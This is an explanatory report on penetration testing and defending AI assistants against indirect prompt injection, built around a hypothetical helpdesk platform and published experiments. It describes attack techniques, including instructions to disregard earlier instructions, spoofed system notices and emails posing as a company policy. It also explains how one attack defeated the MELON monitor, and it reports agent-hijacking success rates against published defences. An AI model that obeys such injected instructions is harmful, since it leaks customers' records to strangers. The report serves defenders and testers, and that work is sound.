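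On 4 June 2026 Microsoft published *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), an advisory for a new flaw, CVE-2026-42824. It describes a "command injection" that let an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. The wording closely resembles the EchoLeak advisory, and both flaws are in the same category of the standard list of software weaknesses. That category also covers ordinary command injection, which involves no language model, so the shared category does not establish that the new flaw was prompt injection. The description mentions no victims and does not give the date the flaw arose, so it is unclear whether the flaw existed during the March audit.

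Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* concerns another flaw of the same general kind, which also required no action from customers. The two advisories are much weaker evidence about prompt injection than EchoLeak, because nobody has explained the attacks step by step, as Aim Labs did for EchoLeak. Customers would have to ask Microsoft whether the flaws involved prompt injection, and could also ask whether the ISO/IEC 42001 auditors will examine the fixes at their next visit.

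## What a penetration test of an AI feature can show

Aim Labs found EchoLeak by attacking Copilot with emails and watching what it did with them. Of the three documents the helpdesk vendor shows buyers, only the penetration test summary could describe this kind of testing. Whether it does depends on what the vendor asked the testers to attack.

### From agreed scope to retest

The vendor and the testers first agree on a written scope that lists the websites, endpoints and accounts the testers may attack, the dates, and anything they must avoid, such as deleting live data. For the helpdesk platform, the scope might cover the login page, the web application and the customer database. The vendor might also give the testers accounts at two invented client companies so they can check whether one can read the other's emails.

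The testers then gather information about the system, look for a way in and try to extend their access until they can do real damage, according to *What Is a Penetration Test for an AI and LLM Application?* by Cobalt, which sells such tests. Unlike a vulnerability scanner, testers exploit the flaws they find. For example, they might find that changing a number in a request opens another client's email, then check whether the same trick opens customer records.

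The testers report each finding with a severity rating, the steps to reproduce it and advice on fixing it. After the vendor's engineers make the fixes, the testers can repeat the attacks in a *retest*. A buyer should check whether the summary was written before or after the retest, because an earlier summary can't show whether the vendor fixed anything.

### Where a yearly test is required

PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, applies to companies that handle card data. It requires a penetration test from outside the network at least once every 12 months and after any significant upgrade or change, according to the text reproduced in WithPCI's *11.4.3 External penetration testing is performed*. The same rule applies to tests from inside the network. A company may use its own staff if they are qualified and organisationally independent. It must also fix the flaws found and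 have the fixes retested, according to Affordable Pentesting, which sells tests.

These rules exist to protect card data. Suppose the helpdesk vendor takes card payments on a separate system. The PCI Security Standards Council's *How often must service providers test penetration testing segmentation controls* explains that service providers must test this kind of separation every six months. Testers could do all of this work without sending the assistant an email.

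SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 set no such interval and don't specifically require a penetration test. Vendors commonly commission a yearly test anyway, because buyers ask for one and auditors accept it as evidence. The vendor decides what the test covers.

### How the assistant stays outside the test

If the vendor's security team reuses last year's scope, the testers receive the same list of websites and endpoints. They might take "web application" to include the assistant, since it appears on the same screen, and type a few hostile questions into it. But the helpdesk attack arrives through the support address, which may not be on the list because it is neither a website nor an account.

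The vendor may also regard the model as its supplier's responsibility. Schellman's *Considerations When Including AI Implementations in Penetration Testing* (2024) explains that established model companies secure their own endpoints and external networks and deal with some privacy concerns. The application's owner still has to protect its access keys, control how the application displays the model's text, and monitor use. This passage doesn't mention hostile emails, so a vendor that read nothing else could leave them out of the test. Schellman also advises clients to ask what the worst outcome would be and have the testers try to cause it. For the helpdesk vendor, that would be a stranger receiving customers' records, so the test would include hostile emails.

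As Cobalt points out, restricted access to a supplier's model is an obstacle to some tests. Testers can't read the supplier's code or examine how it trained the model. They can still test the helpdesk attack by sending an email and seeing what the platform does.

A test can also miss the assistant because of timing. If the testers finish in February and the vendor launches the assistant in March, the test summary will look recent for most of a year even though it doesn't cover the assistant.

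In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)*, which covers all three problems. The guidelines accompany the organisation's AI Controls Matrix, a list of controls for AI systems. Under the guidelines, auditors should confirm that AI features are "explicitly included in routine penetration testing" and that significant changes lead to new assessments or a wider scope. They should also check whether the scope of the company's SOC 2 report or ISO/IEC 27001 certificate included AI risks.

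The word "explicitly" is useful to a buyer because it rules out the argument that "web application" covered the assistant. But the guidelines affect only companies whose auditors use them. They call for prompt injection tests but don't set a number of attacks or a pass mark, and they leave much to the auditor's judgement.

### A test that includes the model

A test of the helpdesk attack could run as follows.

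1. The vendor sets up an invented client company on the platform. Its customer records describe made-up people, each with a home address that appears nowhere else.
2. One tester, who has no account, writes to the company's support address. The instructions for the assistant might be in the body of the email, in a quoted earlier message or in an attachment.
3. A second tester logs in as a support employee and asks the assistant to deal with each email, in the words an employee would use.
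4. The testers record what text the model received, which searches it requested and what the platform sent. If one of the made-up addresses reaches the first tester, the attack has succeeded.
5. The testers send the more promising emails several times, because a model can respond differently to the same text.

Most conventional tests have no equivalent of the last step, because the same request to the same software normally gives the same result. NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit* (2026) argues that methods built for such predictable software fail on AI. An email that fails once might succeed on the tenth try, so the testers should report how many times they sent it.

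Partly successful attacks matter too. Suppose an attacker's email makes the assistant retrieve another customer's record, but the assistant leaves it out of the reply. No data has escaped, but the attacker has controlled the search, and a better email might obtain the record. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation that publishes free security guidance. Its *AI security testing* lists threats to agents that a test of single questions and answers would miss, including unauthorised use of tools and hostile text that persists in an agent's memory.

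The testers also have to look for ordinary flaws around the model. They would check whether the record search verifies permissions, which McHire's server failed to do, and whether the reply screen loads images from outside addresses, which EchoLeak exploited. Schellman warns that adding AI to a web application does not remove its usual weaknesses.

Retesting an AI feature after a fix is harder than retesting ordinary software. If a server failed to check permissions, an engineer adds the check and the tester confirms that the old request now fails. But if a hostile email succeeded against an AI assistant, the engineer might train the filter on that email, and the tester might confirm that the filter blocks it, even though a reworded version would still get through. In a useful retest, the tester would also try new wordings and check whether the engineer changed what the assistant can access.

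### What sellers and OWASP include

HackerOne's *H1 LLM Application Pentest* offers two versions of an AI test. The add-on extends an ordinary test to AI features that supplement a product, such as chat or summaries. The standalone version is for products that depend on AI, including those whose models call tools or act on their own. Both are "point-in-time" assessments, and the retest is optional.

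The standalone version covers all ten risks in the 2025 edition of OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, a widely used ranking of the main security risks in software built on language models. The add-on covers six of them. OWASP published a new edition in August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, produced in partnership with the project, gives the new ranking.

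| Rank in 2026 | Risk | Rank in 2025 | In HackerOne's add-on | In HackerOne's standalone test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | No | Yes |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | No | Yes |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | No | Yes |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Yes | Yes |
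| 8 | Hidden context exposure (2025: system prompt leakage) | 7 | Yes, for system prompts | Yes, for system prompts |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | No | Yes |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Yes | Yes |

*Excessive agency* means that an AI system has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. The helpdesk assistant has it, because it can open every customer's record to answer one customer's email. It belongs in the standalone test under HackerOne's description because it calls tools. But a vendor answering the scoping questions could describe it as a feature that drafts replies inside an existing product, and buy the add-on instead.

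Testers working on the add-on would still try prompt injection and might well find the helpdesk attack. They would have less reason to ask whether the assistant needs so much access, although reducing that access is probably the best fix. A buyer who sees only "LLM application pentest" in a summary can't tell which version of the test the vendor bought.

The new ranking also makes old reports easy to misread, because OWASP numbers its risks. "LLM06" meant excessive agency in the 2025 edition but means unbounded consumption (the uncontrolled use of a model's capacity) in the 2026 edition, so a summary that reports no findings under LLM06 needs to give the year of the edition.

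OWASP's AI Testing Guide is closer to a set of testing instructions than to a list of risks. Version 1.0 appeared in November 2025 and covers the application, the model, the data and the infrastructure, according to Srivastava, in *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*. It has 32 tests, with separate entries for prompt injection, indirect prompt injection and the limits on an agent's behaviour, so a buyer can ask for the results of the indirect test by name. Other tests concern bias, toxic answers and invented facts, so a vendor could truthfully claim to have used the guide without having tested for indirect prompt injection, for example by sending a hostile email.

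### Published figures on findings and repairs

Few figures are available on how often tests of AI features find serious flaws, and they need careful interpretation. *How to Test for Prompt Injection*, by Evolve Security, which sells security tests, cites research that found 31 of 36 applications (86%) vulnerable to prompt injection. The research appears to date from 2023, so it is poor evidence about current products. The percentage also combines serious flaws with harmless ones, such as letting an attacker make the application recite a poem, which would not concern a buyer of the helpdesk platform.

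HackerOne says it drew on hundreds of AI tests when it revised its methods, but neither its service description nor Cobalt's gives a rate of serious findings or repairs. Even a precise rate would cover only companies that chose to pay for a test, and it would depend on severity ratings the seller assigned. The helpdesk vendor's own numbers would be more useful to a buyer, who can ask how many serious findings the last test of the assistant produced and how many are still open.

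Records of real attacks don't establish how serious prompt injection is. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that the new OWASP ranking combines practitioners' judgement with data on thousands of incidents, and that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP says this is because companies work hard to stop it, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible, but attackers may also be using it less than practitioners fear, or victims may not notice it.

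### What 200 failed attacks establish

Suppose the testers send the helpdesk assistant 200 hostile emails and none obtains a customer's record. We can calculate how reassuring that result should be.

The attack success rate, *p*, is here the share of hostile emails that obtain a record. If each email is an independent attempt with the same chance of success, the probability that all 200 fail is (1 − *p*)^200. This probability drops to 5% when *p* is about 1.5%. Statisticians call 1.5% the *95% upper bound* because, if the true rate were higher, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time. A clean result therefore makes rates well above 1.5% unlikely, but it does not show that the rate is zero.

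An attacker who sends 100 emails needs only one to work, and the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^100. The table compares the tester's chance of seeing no successful attack with the attacker's chance of succeeding.

| True success rate per email | Chance that 200 test emails all fail | Chance that at least one of an attacker's 100 emails succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 82% | 10% |
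| 0.5% | 37% | 39% |
| 1% | 13% | 63% |
| 2% | 2% | 87% |

If the true success rate were 1%, about one test in eight would record no successful attack, but an attacker with 100 attempts would still have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To lower the upper bound on the rate to 0.1%, the testers would need about 3,000 failed attempts in a row. Software can easily generate and send that many emails, so the number of attempts is not the main difficulty.

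### Why a real attacker does better than the formula

The formula assumes that the 200 emails are independent, but testers usually build many emails from a few ideas. Suppose they wrote ten versions each of 20 attacks. If the versions of an attack tend to succeed or fail together, the test is closer to 20 independent attempts than 200. The upper bound for 20 failed attempts is about 14%, more than nine times the bound for 200.

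Public collections of attacks have the same weakness. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) surveys prompt injection attacks and introduces a classification of them called PIAtlas. The survey describes six ways of building an attack, but the 2,000 attack templates it examined from ASB, a benchmark for agents, use only two of them. The templates also repeat the same 400 tool names inside a few standard wordings. A vendor could test its assistant against all 2,000 and learn little about how it handles attacks built in the other four ways.

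The formula also assumes that every email has the same chance of success, as if the attacker drew them at random from the tester's list. A skilled attacker learns from each failure. If the helpdesk assistant replies with a summary of the hostile email, the attacker can see how it interpreted the text and revise the next attempt. If the vendor offers trial accounts, the attacker can open one, fill it with invented customers and practise until an attack works. The real target may then receive only one email. In laboratory experiments, such adaptive attacks have succeeded far more often than attacks from a fixed list.

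The formula can overstate an attacker's chances. An attacker who sends the same email 100 times has much less than a 63% chance of succeeding, because an email that fails once will often fail again. The vendor might also notice 50 strange messages from one sender and block the address. But neither of these helps the vendor much against an attacker who has practised elsewhere.

### PIAtlas and the limits of any list

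In their survey, Damianakis and Psounis note that a model's vocabulary contains roughly 100,000 tokens, so an attacker could send about 10^250 different texts of 50 tokens. Nobody can test more than a tiny share of them. The figure exaggerates the practical problem, since almost all of those texts are gibberish. The survey's main contribution is to classify the ways attackers build texts that work.

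It divides them into six classes. For the helpdesk assistant, they might look like this:

- *instruction manipulation*: the email simply tells the assistant to find another customer's record, or to disregard earlier instructions;
- *structural spoofing*: the attacker formats part of the email to look like a notice from the platform;
- *obfuscation*: the instruction is in code, in another language or in unusual wording;
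- *social engineering*: the writer claims to be the company's privacy officer, with an urgent legal deadline;
- *scenario framing*: the email describes the exchange as a training exercise with fictional customers;
- *output coercion*: the email demands a completed form as the reply and forbids a refusal.

Damianakis and Psounis used a language model to label 4,663 attack templates from 13 benchmarks, and the first author checked a sample of the labels by hand. Several benchmarks that researchers commonly use to evaluate defences for agents covered only two to four of the six classes, and none of them contained scenario framing.

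They also labelled 4,000 templates from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people revised their attacks against the defences of a simulated email assistant. Obfuscation appeared in 69% of these templates, compared with 5% in the benchmarks, and structural spoofing appeared in 76%, compared with 35%. A defence that did well on a benchmark might therefore face quite different attacks in real use.

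The percentages include everything the competitors tried, whether or not it worked. Only about 2% of the distinct submissions to LLMail-Inject and one other competition achieved their objective, so obfuscation may have been popular but mostly useless. Still, a tester who left it out would be skipping a technique that people often try against a live defence.

The survey suggests measuring a test by the classes it covers as well as by the number of attacks. A helpdesk vendor could report that its testers built several different attacks in each of the six classes and revised the best ones. This would be more informative than a count of 200 attacks, but it would not make the test complete. Damianakis and Psounis call the six classes a heuristic approximation and would add a seventh if attackers found one. They have not yet shown that testing by class finds flaws faster.

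Their classes also deliberately exclude how the text reaches the model. In many of the 13 real incidents and demonstrations they reviewed, the delivery was the important part, such as a hidden comment in a web page or an image that carried data out. Helpdesk testers could cover all six classes using only the body of an email, without testing attachments.

OWASP's new guidance suggests a way around part of this problem. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it advises designing the surrounding system on the assumption that someone will eventually get past the model's defences, and limiting what the model can do. Testers can make the same assumption. They can take the model's place and request the searches and replies an attacker would want, rather than look for an email that fools the model.

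If the platform limits the assistant to a verified sender's records, every request for another customer's record should fail, and the testers can check this as they would any permission system. The result doesn't depend on how the attacker words the email. But it covers only the actions the testers requested, and the assistant could still be tricked into giving the sender false information or a rude reply.

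### What makes a result out of date

The results of a conventional penetration test also go out of date, but an AI feature can change without a new software release. At least four kinds of change would make the helpdesk vendor's test result unreliable.

A new model is the most obvious reason to repeat the test. If the model company replaces the version behind the assistant, all 200 emails must be sent again. A more capable model is not necessarily harder to fool. Damianakis and Psounis cite research in which models' weaknesses depended more on their family and training than on their capability. The new model might be fooled by different emails than the old one was.

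A change to the assistant's standing instructions could also undo a safeguard that the test result depended on. For example, a product manager might take a minute to add instructions to be more helpful and stop asking employees for confirmation.

A new tool changes what a successful attack can do. Suppose the vendor lets the assistant issue refunds after the test. An attacker whose email previously got only a wrong answer might now get money, and the testers never tried to get a refund because the assistant couldn't issue one.

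A new data source gives attackers another way to reach the assistant. If the assistant starts to read product reviews, an attacker can leave instructions in a review without emailing the support address. The earlier test would still be accurate about emails, but it would not cover reviews.

PCI DSS requires a new test after a significant change. Affordable Pentesting gives examples such as a new system component or a major infrastructure upgrade, and a company could reasonably conclude that an edited prompt is neither. The Cloud Security Alliance also recommends automated security tests with each software release. The helpdesk vendor could keep its 200 emails and resend them after every change to the model, instructions, tools or data, which would quickly reveal some new weaknesses. But the engineers will fix the weaknesses they find this way, so over time the assistant will do better against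 those emails than against new attacks. The vendor would still need people to write new attacks. AIUC-1, a certification scheme for AI agents, requires new technical tests every quarter.

### What a finding proves

Testing is still useful because a successful attack is much stronger evidence than a failed one. If a single email makes the helpdesk assistant send a made-up customer's address to the tester, then the tested version can leak customer data this way. The buyer can accept this without assuming independence, and the vendor can't rebut it by pointing out that the other 199 emails failed.

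The vendor can still argue about how much the finding matters, for example because the testers had turned off the setting that requires an employee to approve each reply, or because the email worked only once in 50 tries. These arguments are useful because they lead to specific questions. The testers can repeat the attack with the default settings, and the vendor can find out how many clients have turned approval off.

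Testers also find flaws that document reviewers are likely to miss. Each safeguard that EchoLeak defeated could look reasonable when described on its own, and Aim Labs found the way past them by trying to get data out. Paid testers can miss flaws too, as Paradox.ai's did with the old McHire account, but the vendor can fix each one they find.

The value of a finding depends on the repair. The helpdesk vendor could block just the one email that worked, but limiting the assistant's search to the sender's own records would also stop many emails that the testers never thought of.

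## Experiments on defences against prompt injection

A vendor can try to make its AI assistant recognise hostile instructions by training the model, adding warnings to its prompt or filtering incoming text. It can also assume that the model will sometimes obey an attacker, and limit what the model can do when that happens. Researchers have put much more effort into attacking recognition methods than into attacking these limits. In 2025 they broke most of the recognition methods they tested, including several that had looked almost perfect in their inventors' own tests.

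### One model, old attacks and new ones

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which describes an early experiment with AgentDojo. This benchmark from ETH Zurich gives an agent simulated tools for office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. In each test, the agent starts an ordinary task for its user and comes across text containing instructions to do something harmful. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out those instructions.

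The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models on AgentDojo. The strongest of the benchmark's stock attacks succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and measured them on others, so they couldn't tailor an attack to the tasks used to measure it. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the travel, banking and Slack settings, although the testers had not designed them for those.

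Both measurements used the same model. A vendor that had used only the stock attacks could have accurately reported the 11%, and its customers would have badly misjudged their risk.

CAISI also repeated attacks for five harmful tasks 25 times each, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would almost always succeed, so some tasks must have been much harder than others. They ranged from sending a stranger a harmless email to emailing out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. Attackers rarely managed to steal the files, but CAISI warns against ignoring this risk because the harm would be so great. A buyer of the helpdesk platform should likewise ask how often testers obtained another customer's record.

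### Twelve published defences

Nine months later, in *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, including two that team members had helped create. Ten were defences against prompt injection and two against jailbreaking. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. According to Nasr and colleagues, such evaluations usually rely on a fixed list of known attacks or on a general-purpose attack program not adjusted to the defence.

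The team, which included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose and adjusted its attacks for each defence. Each attack program repeatedly proposes a hostile text, sends it to the defended system, scores the result and uses the score to write a better text. Against agents, the team mostly used a version in which a language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts, up to 800 times per test. Another version trains the attacking model on the scores of its attempts. A third needs access to the target model's internal calculations, which it uses to estimate which words to change.

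The table groups the ten prompt injection defences by method. For the agent tests, the rate is the share of scenarios in which the program found at least one attack that worked.

| Method | How it might work on the helpdesk platform | Result against adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The platform marks which text the model should trust, or repeats the employee's request after the email | Over 95% success against both defences |
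| Training | The model's maker trains it on examples of attacks | 96% against MetaSecAlign, which had reported 2% on stock attacks; success in every case against StruQ |
| Filtering | A separate model checks each email and blocks suspicious ones | Over 90% against three filters and 71% against the fourth, PIGuard |
| Secret check | The platform runs a hidden test whose details the attacker supposedly doesn't know | 95% against MELON when the attacker knew its design and 76% otherwise; success in every case against Data Sentinel |

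The attacks on MELON are an example of adapting to a defence. MELON runs the model once with the user's request and once with an instruction to summarise the same material. If the model makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the hostile text, and MELON raises an alarm. The attack program wrote a text telling the model to disregard the hostile instructions whenever its task was to summarise. The harmful call then appeared only in the run with the user's request, so MELON found no matching call.

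The filters failed because an attack can read like ordinary office correspondence, as the EchoLeak email did. One successful text was written as a company policy that required employees to log every rescheduled meeting by deleting a certain file. A filter strict enough to stop such messages will also block legitimate ones. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model, the agent completed 74% of its legitimate tasks without a filter but only 39% with either PIGuard or the filter from Protect AI. A third filter, PromptGuard, barely reduced task completion, but attackers still succeeded in 94% of scenarios.

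The very high success rates depend partly on the model. When the team combined the same agent defences with OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, its adaptive program succeeded in 47% to 81% of scenarios. GPT-5 Mini without any added defence is also the clearest example of how testing with stock attacks can mislead, because all of those attacks failed but the adaptive program succeeded in 75% of scenarios.

#### The human competition

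Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people tried to write successful attacks. They report that the competitors defeated every challenge. In the 29 scenarios that both the competitors and the search program attempted, at least one person succeeded in all of them, while the program succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the people, because many of them worked on each scenario and the program had only one run.

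The competition also shows how much a defence's reported strength depends on the unit of measurement. Competitors defeated MELON on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, although only 0.4% of the attacks they submitted succeeded. A vendor could truthfully advertise that figure as the defence's attack success rate.

Some of the attacking programs could see how confident a filter was in each decision, which a stranger emailing the helpdesk platform would not see, so a vendor might object that these attackers had unrealistic advantages. Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power, as is conventional in security research. The competitors had much less information but still succeeded. The researchers still recommend filters as one layer of defence, since they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks.

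### Success rates in 2026

The 2025 rates are out of date for products that use the latest models. AI companies now train their models against automated attackers, and some publish attack success rates for repeated attempts. The table gives figures from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. The Opus 4.6 figures are as reported by VentureBeat. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the others, which were measured on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

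| Model | Test | Safeguards outside the model | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Restricted coding environment | Off | 0% | 0% in 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Operating a graphical interface | Off | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Gray Swan benchmark | Not specified with the figures | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
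| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Gray Swan benchmark | Not specified with the figures | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |

The Opus 4.6 results can't be compared directly with the later ones because the tests differ. But they show that a single attack success rate for a model means little. Attacks never succeeded in the coding environment, yet they usually succeeded eventually through the graphical interface. There, the success rate after 200 attempts was still 57.1% with Anthropic's additional safeguards, down from 78.6% without them.

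Other companies' models did worse on the Gray Swan benchmark. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts in 16.5% of cases against Meta's Muse Spark, the most resistant of them, and in 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reported no successful attacks across 129 scenarios on a web-browsing agent running on Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The true success rate could still be about 2%, by the calculation for failed attacks in a penetration test.

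OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of indirect attacks the model withstood rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so attacks still succeed on 0.21% of queries. The passage reporting this result doesn't specify any safeguards outside the model. OpenAI measured this with its own automated attacker, GPT-Red, and had used the same approach to train the model. Some of the improvement may therefore be specific to GPT-Red's style of attack, although OpenAI also had Gray Swan test the model. OpenAI has retired two older prompt injection tests because recent models score too well on them for the results to be useful.

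Attackers are improving too. In a comparison published by OpenAI, GPT-Red found a working attack on the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human testers found one in 13%. In the 2025 competition, people had done better than the attack program tested there. A resistance score from 2026 therefore measures resistance only to the attackers of that year, and the same system may score lower against better attack programs.

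The companies chose and published most of these figures themselves. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* is a more independent source, although CAISI worked on the analysis with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. It covers a public contest, hosted by Gray Swan, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. At least one attack succeeded against every model. Success rates varied widely between models, and the more capable ones were not consistently safer. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models often worked on weaker ones too, but attacks that worked on weaker models seldom worked on the most resistant ones. If the helpdesk vendor switched to a cheaper and less resistant model, attackers might already have texts that worked on it.

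Defences have improved, and a buyer should not judge a product that runs on Opus 5 by an 81% attack success rate from January 2025. But a rate of 0.2% can still matter for a system that reads strangers' emails all day. If an attacker sends one hostile email to each of a thousand companies that use the helpdesk platform, the attacker can expect to obtain records from two of them. The vendor's rate might be higher or lower, because the published figures describe a model in a test environment, and the helpdesk assistant has its own instructions and tools.

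### CaMeL on the helpdesk platform

In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed a different kind of defence, called CaMeL, whose security does not depend on a model recognising attacks. It builds on Willison's idea of using two models, one that plans the work and never reads untrusted text, and another that reads the text but has no tools. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper that extends the design, explains how the parts fit together.

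In a hypothetical attack, a support employee tells the helpdesk assistant to answer ticket 4127 with the delivery date of the order mentioned in the ticket. The ticket's email is from an attacker who wants the record of another customer, Maria.

1. The planning model receives the employee's request but not the email. It writes a short program: fetch the ticket, extract the order number, look up the order, draft a reply with the delivery date and send the reply to the ticket's sender.
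2. The *interpreter*, a piece of ordinary software, runs the program. When it fetches the email, it attaches labels that record where the text came from and who may read it.
3. The interpreter gives the email to the reading model and asks for the order number. The email contains an instruction to search for Maria's record. The reading model may be fooled, but it can't run a search, and the program has no step that would do so on its behalf.
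4. A cleverer attacker gets the reading model to return Maria's order number. The program then looks up her order. The interpreter labels the result as readable only by Maria and the company's support staff.
5. Before it sends the reply, the interpreter applies a rule that every recipient must be allowed to read everything in the message. The attacker may not read Maria's order, so the interpreter refuses.

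The fixed program stops the attack in step 3 because text in the email cannot add an action. It does not stop the attack in step 4, which changes only the order number and not the planned actions, so CaMeL also needs the labels and the rule. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives a related example, in which hostile text changes the recipient's address and the rules block the message.

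A conventional restriction on the assistant's network access would be too coarse to stop private data from leaking. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a system can send email at all, an attacker can put private data in a plausible email. CaMeL instead checks each message based on where its contents came from.

#### What CaMeL costs

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) summarises CaMeL's published results on AgentDojo. The agent completed 77% of its tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it, and none of the attacks CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded. With CaMeL, the agent also used nearly three times as much text, which raises the cost of running the model. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that the loss of function will shrink as models become better at planning and writing code.

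The loss could be larger on the helpdesk platform than on the benchmark. An employee is more likely to say "deal with this complaint" than to specify an order number and a delivery date. The planning model would then have to choose an action without information on whether the customer wants a refund, a new parcel or an apology. Narisetty and colleagues consider such tasks, in which untrusted text has to determine the action, the deepest open problem for these defences. The usual answer is to ask the user for approval, which doesn't help if a tired employee approves everything.

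#### What its guarantee assumes

CaMeL treats the employee's request as trustworthy. If the employee copies a paragraph from the attacker's email into the request, the planning model reads it as an instruction. CaMeL also depends on data being labelled correctly from the start. If the vendor imports old customer records without marking who may read them, the interpreter may not block a reply that contains one.

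Harm is still possible even when every label is correct. An email might make the reading model draft a reply that promises a full refund. The reply contains no private data and goes to the sender, so the rule allows it. CaMeL's guarantee explicitly excludes such misleading text.

CaMeL's designers also showed that their system can leak information indirectly, through a *side channel*. For example, an attacker might cause the program to stop with an error only if a certain customer has an unpaid bill. The attacker never sees the bill but can infer that it exists when no reply arrives. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that the planning model writes its programs in a restricted form of Python, whose features make it hard to prove in advance where information will go.

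Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL out of their experiment. In most of their scenarios, a CaMeL agent could settle its plan before reading any hostile text, so their attacks would have been bound to fail against it. They also noted that such designs suit only a limited set of tasks. Five of the researchers had helped create CaMeL, so a determined attack by outsiders would be particularly valuable.

### Six ways to restrict an agent

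CaMeL is an elaborate version of one of six design patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so each pattern restricts what an agent can do.

| Pattern | Restriction | Example on the helpdesk platform |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | The assistant can send a customer one of ten prepared links |
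| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads untrusted text | An email can't add a record search, but can distort the reply |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and may return only a limited kind of answer | One copy per email answers yes or no to "Is this about a late parcel?" |
| Dual LLM | The model with tools never reads untrusted text, and the model that reads it has no tools | The planning model can send a drafted reply without seeing its contents |
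| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program before any software processes the untrusted text | CaMeL works this way |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes text that the model no longer needs | The platform turns a customer's message into a search and removes the message before the model writes the answer |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that an email assistant either plan first, with or without a full program, or use the dual LLM pattern. For a customer service chatbot, they suggest the action selector or context minimisation. The helpdesk assistant resembles both, and its vendor could use different patterns for different jobs. Map-reduce allows only limited answers, but these are enough to sort emails by topic. Questions about passwords could go to an action selector that sends the right link. The vendor would then need a more permissive design only for complaints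 that require a record search and a written answer.

### An adaptive attack on a defence outside the model

A vendor has to rebuild its agent to use CaMeL. Progent, another defence that works outside the model, can sit between an existing agent and its tools. It checks every tool call against rules about which tools the agent may use and with what inputs. In its developers' tests, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%.

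Narisetty and colleagues warn that most such results come from fixed lists of attacks, the method that had made the 12 earlier defences look strong. They therefore wrote an adaptive attack on Progent. Software enforces Progent's rules, but a language model writes them and can loosen them as the agent works. The attack described the harmful action as a routine, already authorised step to try to get the model to permit it.

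The researchers used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, both to run the agent and to write the rules. In each of three AgentDojo settings, they gave the agent eight user tasks, combined with all the harmful tasks in that setting. They repeated the experiment three times.

| Setting | Attack success without Progent | With Progent, stock attack | With Progent, adaptive attack | Legitimate tasks completed under the stock attack, without and with Progent |
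|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% and 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% and 20.8% |
| Office work | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% and 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% and 27.1% |

Progent clearly helped, but it did not stop every attack. The results from the office setting are not evidence of Progent's security, because the agent ignored the attacks there even without a defence. Excluding that setting, the three average attack success rates are about 39%, 6% and 4%.

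The adaptive attack did worse on average than the stock attack, which suggests that it was weak. Narisetty and colleagues think that disguising the harmful action as routine also made the agent less likely to carry it out. They used one handwritten template, whereas Nasr and colleagues used a program that could revise its text hundreds of times. This experiment doesn't show how Progent would do against such a program.

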